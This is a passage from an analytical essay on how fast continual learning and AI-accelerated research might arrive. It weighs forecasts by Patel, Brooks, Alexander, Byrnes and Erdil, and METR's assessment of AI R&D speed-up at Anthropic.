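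Mowshowitz's simpler explanation for the spending is that reinforcement learning works and learning on the fly doesn't yet. The purchases are therefore good evidence about the methods available in 2025 but weaker evidence about how long the next one will take. A company that expected the environments to be obsolete in two years would still buy them if they paid for themselves before then.

Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its competitors, because he thought they would work out how the feature was built and copy it. He also expected diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

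As of 24 November 2026, Patel still thought that models lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He said, for example, that GPT-6 could solve a famous open problem in mathematics but couldn't replace his video editor. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude don't confirm his forecast for 2026, because both existed before he made it.

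The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects longer delays. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates the time needed for research from the time needed for adoption:

| Step | Brooks's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| From a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| From a well-engineered software product to mass adoption | typically 20 years or more |
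| From there to reshaping the economy | over 50 years of continuous large-scale use |

Neural networks took even longer than Brooks's first estimate. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, but neural networks didn't become the main method for labelling images until 2012, and large language models came about a decade later. He does allow for a rush of work once an idea succeeds in the laboratory, with major improvements every six months or so.

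Brooks's research estimate is hard to apply to continual learning because it is unclear when the clock started. If it started when researchers identified catastrophic forgetting, the 10 to 20 years ended long ago. His estimate for software is about businesses reorganising their work, which takes longer than switching on a feature. Reasoning models reached users sooner than that estimate would suggest, as OpenAI gave them to all ChatGPT users less than a year after previewing o1. But an improvement to a product that people already use can spread much faster than a new product.

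When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called it the usual mistake of thinking that this time is different. Patel quotes a better objection from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that skilled immigrants join a new economy almost immediately, so an AI that could learn like them should be able to do the same. On this view, adoption is slow because current models can't learn on the job, and the delay would shrink if continual learning worked.

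### The case for fast progress

In 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued that even people who think language models will never reach human-level AI should not expect a long wait. His essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule gives this chance of waiting at least another *t* years:

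a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. These estimates are based only on dates, not on current research, so they mainly show that a confident forecast of a long wait needs better support.

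Alexander's second argument is that a new paradigm could scale quickly once discovered. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the compute. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could therefore train very large models with it almost at once. If language models stopped improving, he would expect a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had, and then further progress.

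The history only partly supports this. GPT-3 came just under three years after the 2017 transformer paper and used about 8,000 times as much compute as the paper's experiments. ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3. In that time OpenAI trained larger models, but it also learned to train them on human preferences, which Alexander lists as a separate advance. Developers also discovered that they had been training their models on too little text. If OpenAI had owned today's chips in 2017, it could have saved much of the first three years, but it would still have had to learn both things.

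In his 2025 essay "Foom and Doom", Byrnes makes the stronger prediction that very little research will separate an unimpressive version of a new method from an extremely powerful one. He thinks the brain relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm, and that a similar one will need far less data and computing than language models do once researchers find it. He expects such brain-like AI to be the next generation of the technology, and works on its safety (Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*).

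Evidence from past language models can't refute this, because Byrnes is writing about a different kind of system, but it also offers only limited support. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became good at competition mathematics in a single training run, but it started from a fully pretrained model and was a poor product. A brain-like system would not start from a pretrained model unless researchers combined it with a language model.

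### What spare compute can't speed up

Alexander is right that compute would not delay the first steps. A convincing demonstration that took 10^22 FLOP would need only 0.01% of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The world's supply of AI computing has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

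But companies already use most of this capacity to serve customers and improve existing models, so a new paradigm would have to compete with both uses. Alexander himself doubts that leading developers will risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. Second Thoughts also predicts that some sources of rapid growth will run out, since chip factories could redirect their spare capacity to AI only once.

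Pretraining's second advantage over continual learning was that a vast amount of digital text already existed. Far fewer records cover months of one person's work and show which decisions turned out well, and many of those are confidential.

New records take time to create. If an agent learns from sales that take a month to close, it can complete only about 12 rounds a year of trying, seeing the result and improving. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. Running a million agents in parallel gives the developer more experience in each round, but not more rounds. Byrnes would object that people learn a job in far fewer than 10,400 rounds, and that this delay would matter much less for a method that learned as efficiently as people do.

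Some faults also appear slowly. Testing directly whether a model retains a client's instructions for six months takes six months. Developers can instead feed it six months of recorded work in a day, but its actions can't change what happens next in the recording, so the test misses mistakes that build up through the model's own decisions.

Serving is probably the easiest of these problems to predict. A version of continual learning based on notes or small adapters could spread quickly, because it would run on the same chips and software as current models. A version that needed a full set of weights for each user would be practical only for customers with very valuable work, unless memory became much cheaper. The growth of reasoning training, which OpenAI made standard within a year, is therefore a reasonable precedent only for the first kind.

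### Whether AI can shorten refinement

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research. The best available evidence on how far this has changed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff.

Their main estimate, that the pace doubled (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), applies to well-specified tasks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

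Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. People still directed the research, and AI helped them more often than it worked alone.

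The acceleration is clearer in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He adds that the result surprised many people, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Staff gave much higher figures. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing. Writing code faster also doesn't necessarily shorten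 the wait for a training run to finish.

Outsiders have to trust METR more than they should, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher by comparison.

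If the speed-up also applied to continual learning, it would shorten Patel's 5 to 10 years considerably, but only for work that AI can accelerate. Suppose refinement would normally take *T* years, AI makes research *s* times as fast, and a share *w* of the time goes on waiting for things AI can't hurry, such as results from real jobs. The total time is then:

T × (w + (1 − w) / s)

| Research speed-up | 5 years, no waiting | 5 years, one third waiting | 10 years, no waiting | 10 years, one third waiting |
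| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 3.8 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.6 |

If a third of the ten years were spent waiting, even a 12-fold speed-up of the rest would leave a total of nearly four years. The one-third share is only an illustration, and Patel may have allowed for some help from AI in his forecast. The speed-up could also keep growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

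Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks the change could be much larger. In his November 2026 post on pretraining loss, he considers it conceivable that AI will produce a flood of pretraining advances as early as 2027, comparable to its advances in mathematics. He doesn't give a probability.

Patel now expects something similar. In December 2025 he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would discover how to build human-level AI. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers and will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks narrower systems will be good enough to solve continual learning, though he hasn't concluded that it is nearly solved.

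Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years, models went from making mistakes in four-digit addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems by combining known ideas with great persistence. Patel thinks this approach is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because companies need recipes that work and care little about theory. His friend Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

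The comparison is imperfect because checking a proof takes a computer little compute, while testing a new training recipe may take a lot. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hard part of AI research is defining good measures and building the data and environments behind them. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss and the time a model needs to master an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can handle without experts from other fields.

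This answer is good for pretraining but only partial for continual learning. Giving a model an unfamiliar game tests how quickly it learns, and a program can score the result. But the test doesn't show whether the model can work for months without forgetting its earlier skills or absorbing false information from users. AI could therefore speed up the search for a better learning algorithm well before anyone knew whether the resulting system was safe to leave running.

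The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical about timing. In a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he gave around a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

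Erdil is sceptical even though he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about both 2027 and 2040, AI will be able to win any game more than a decade before it can do any job, and Patel's video-game measure will have been a poor guide to when continual learning was ready for work.
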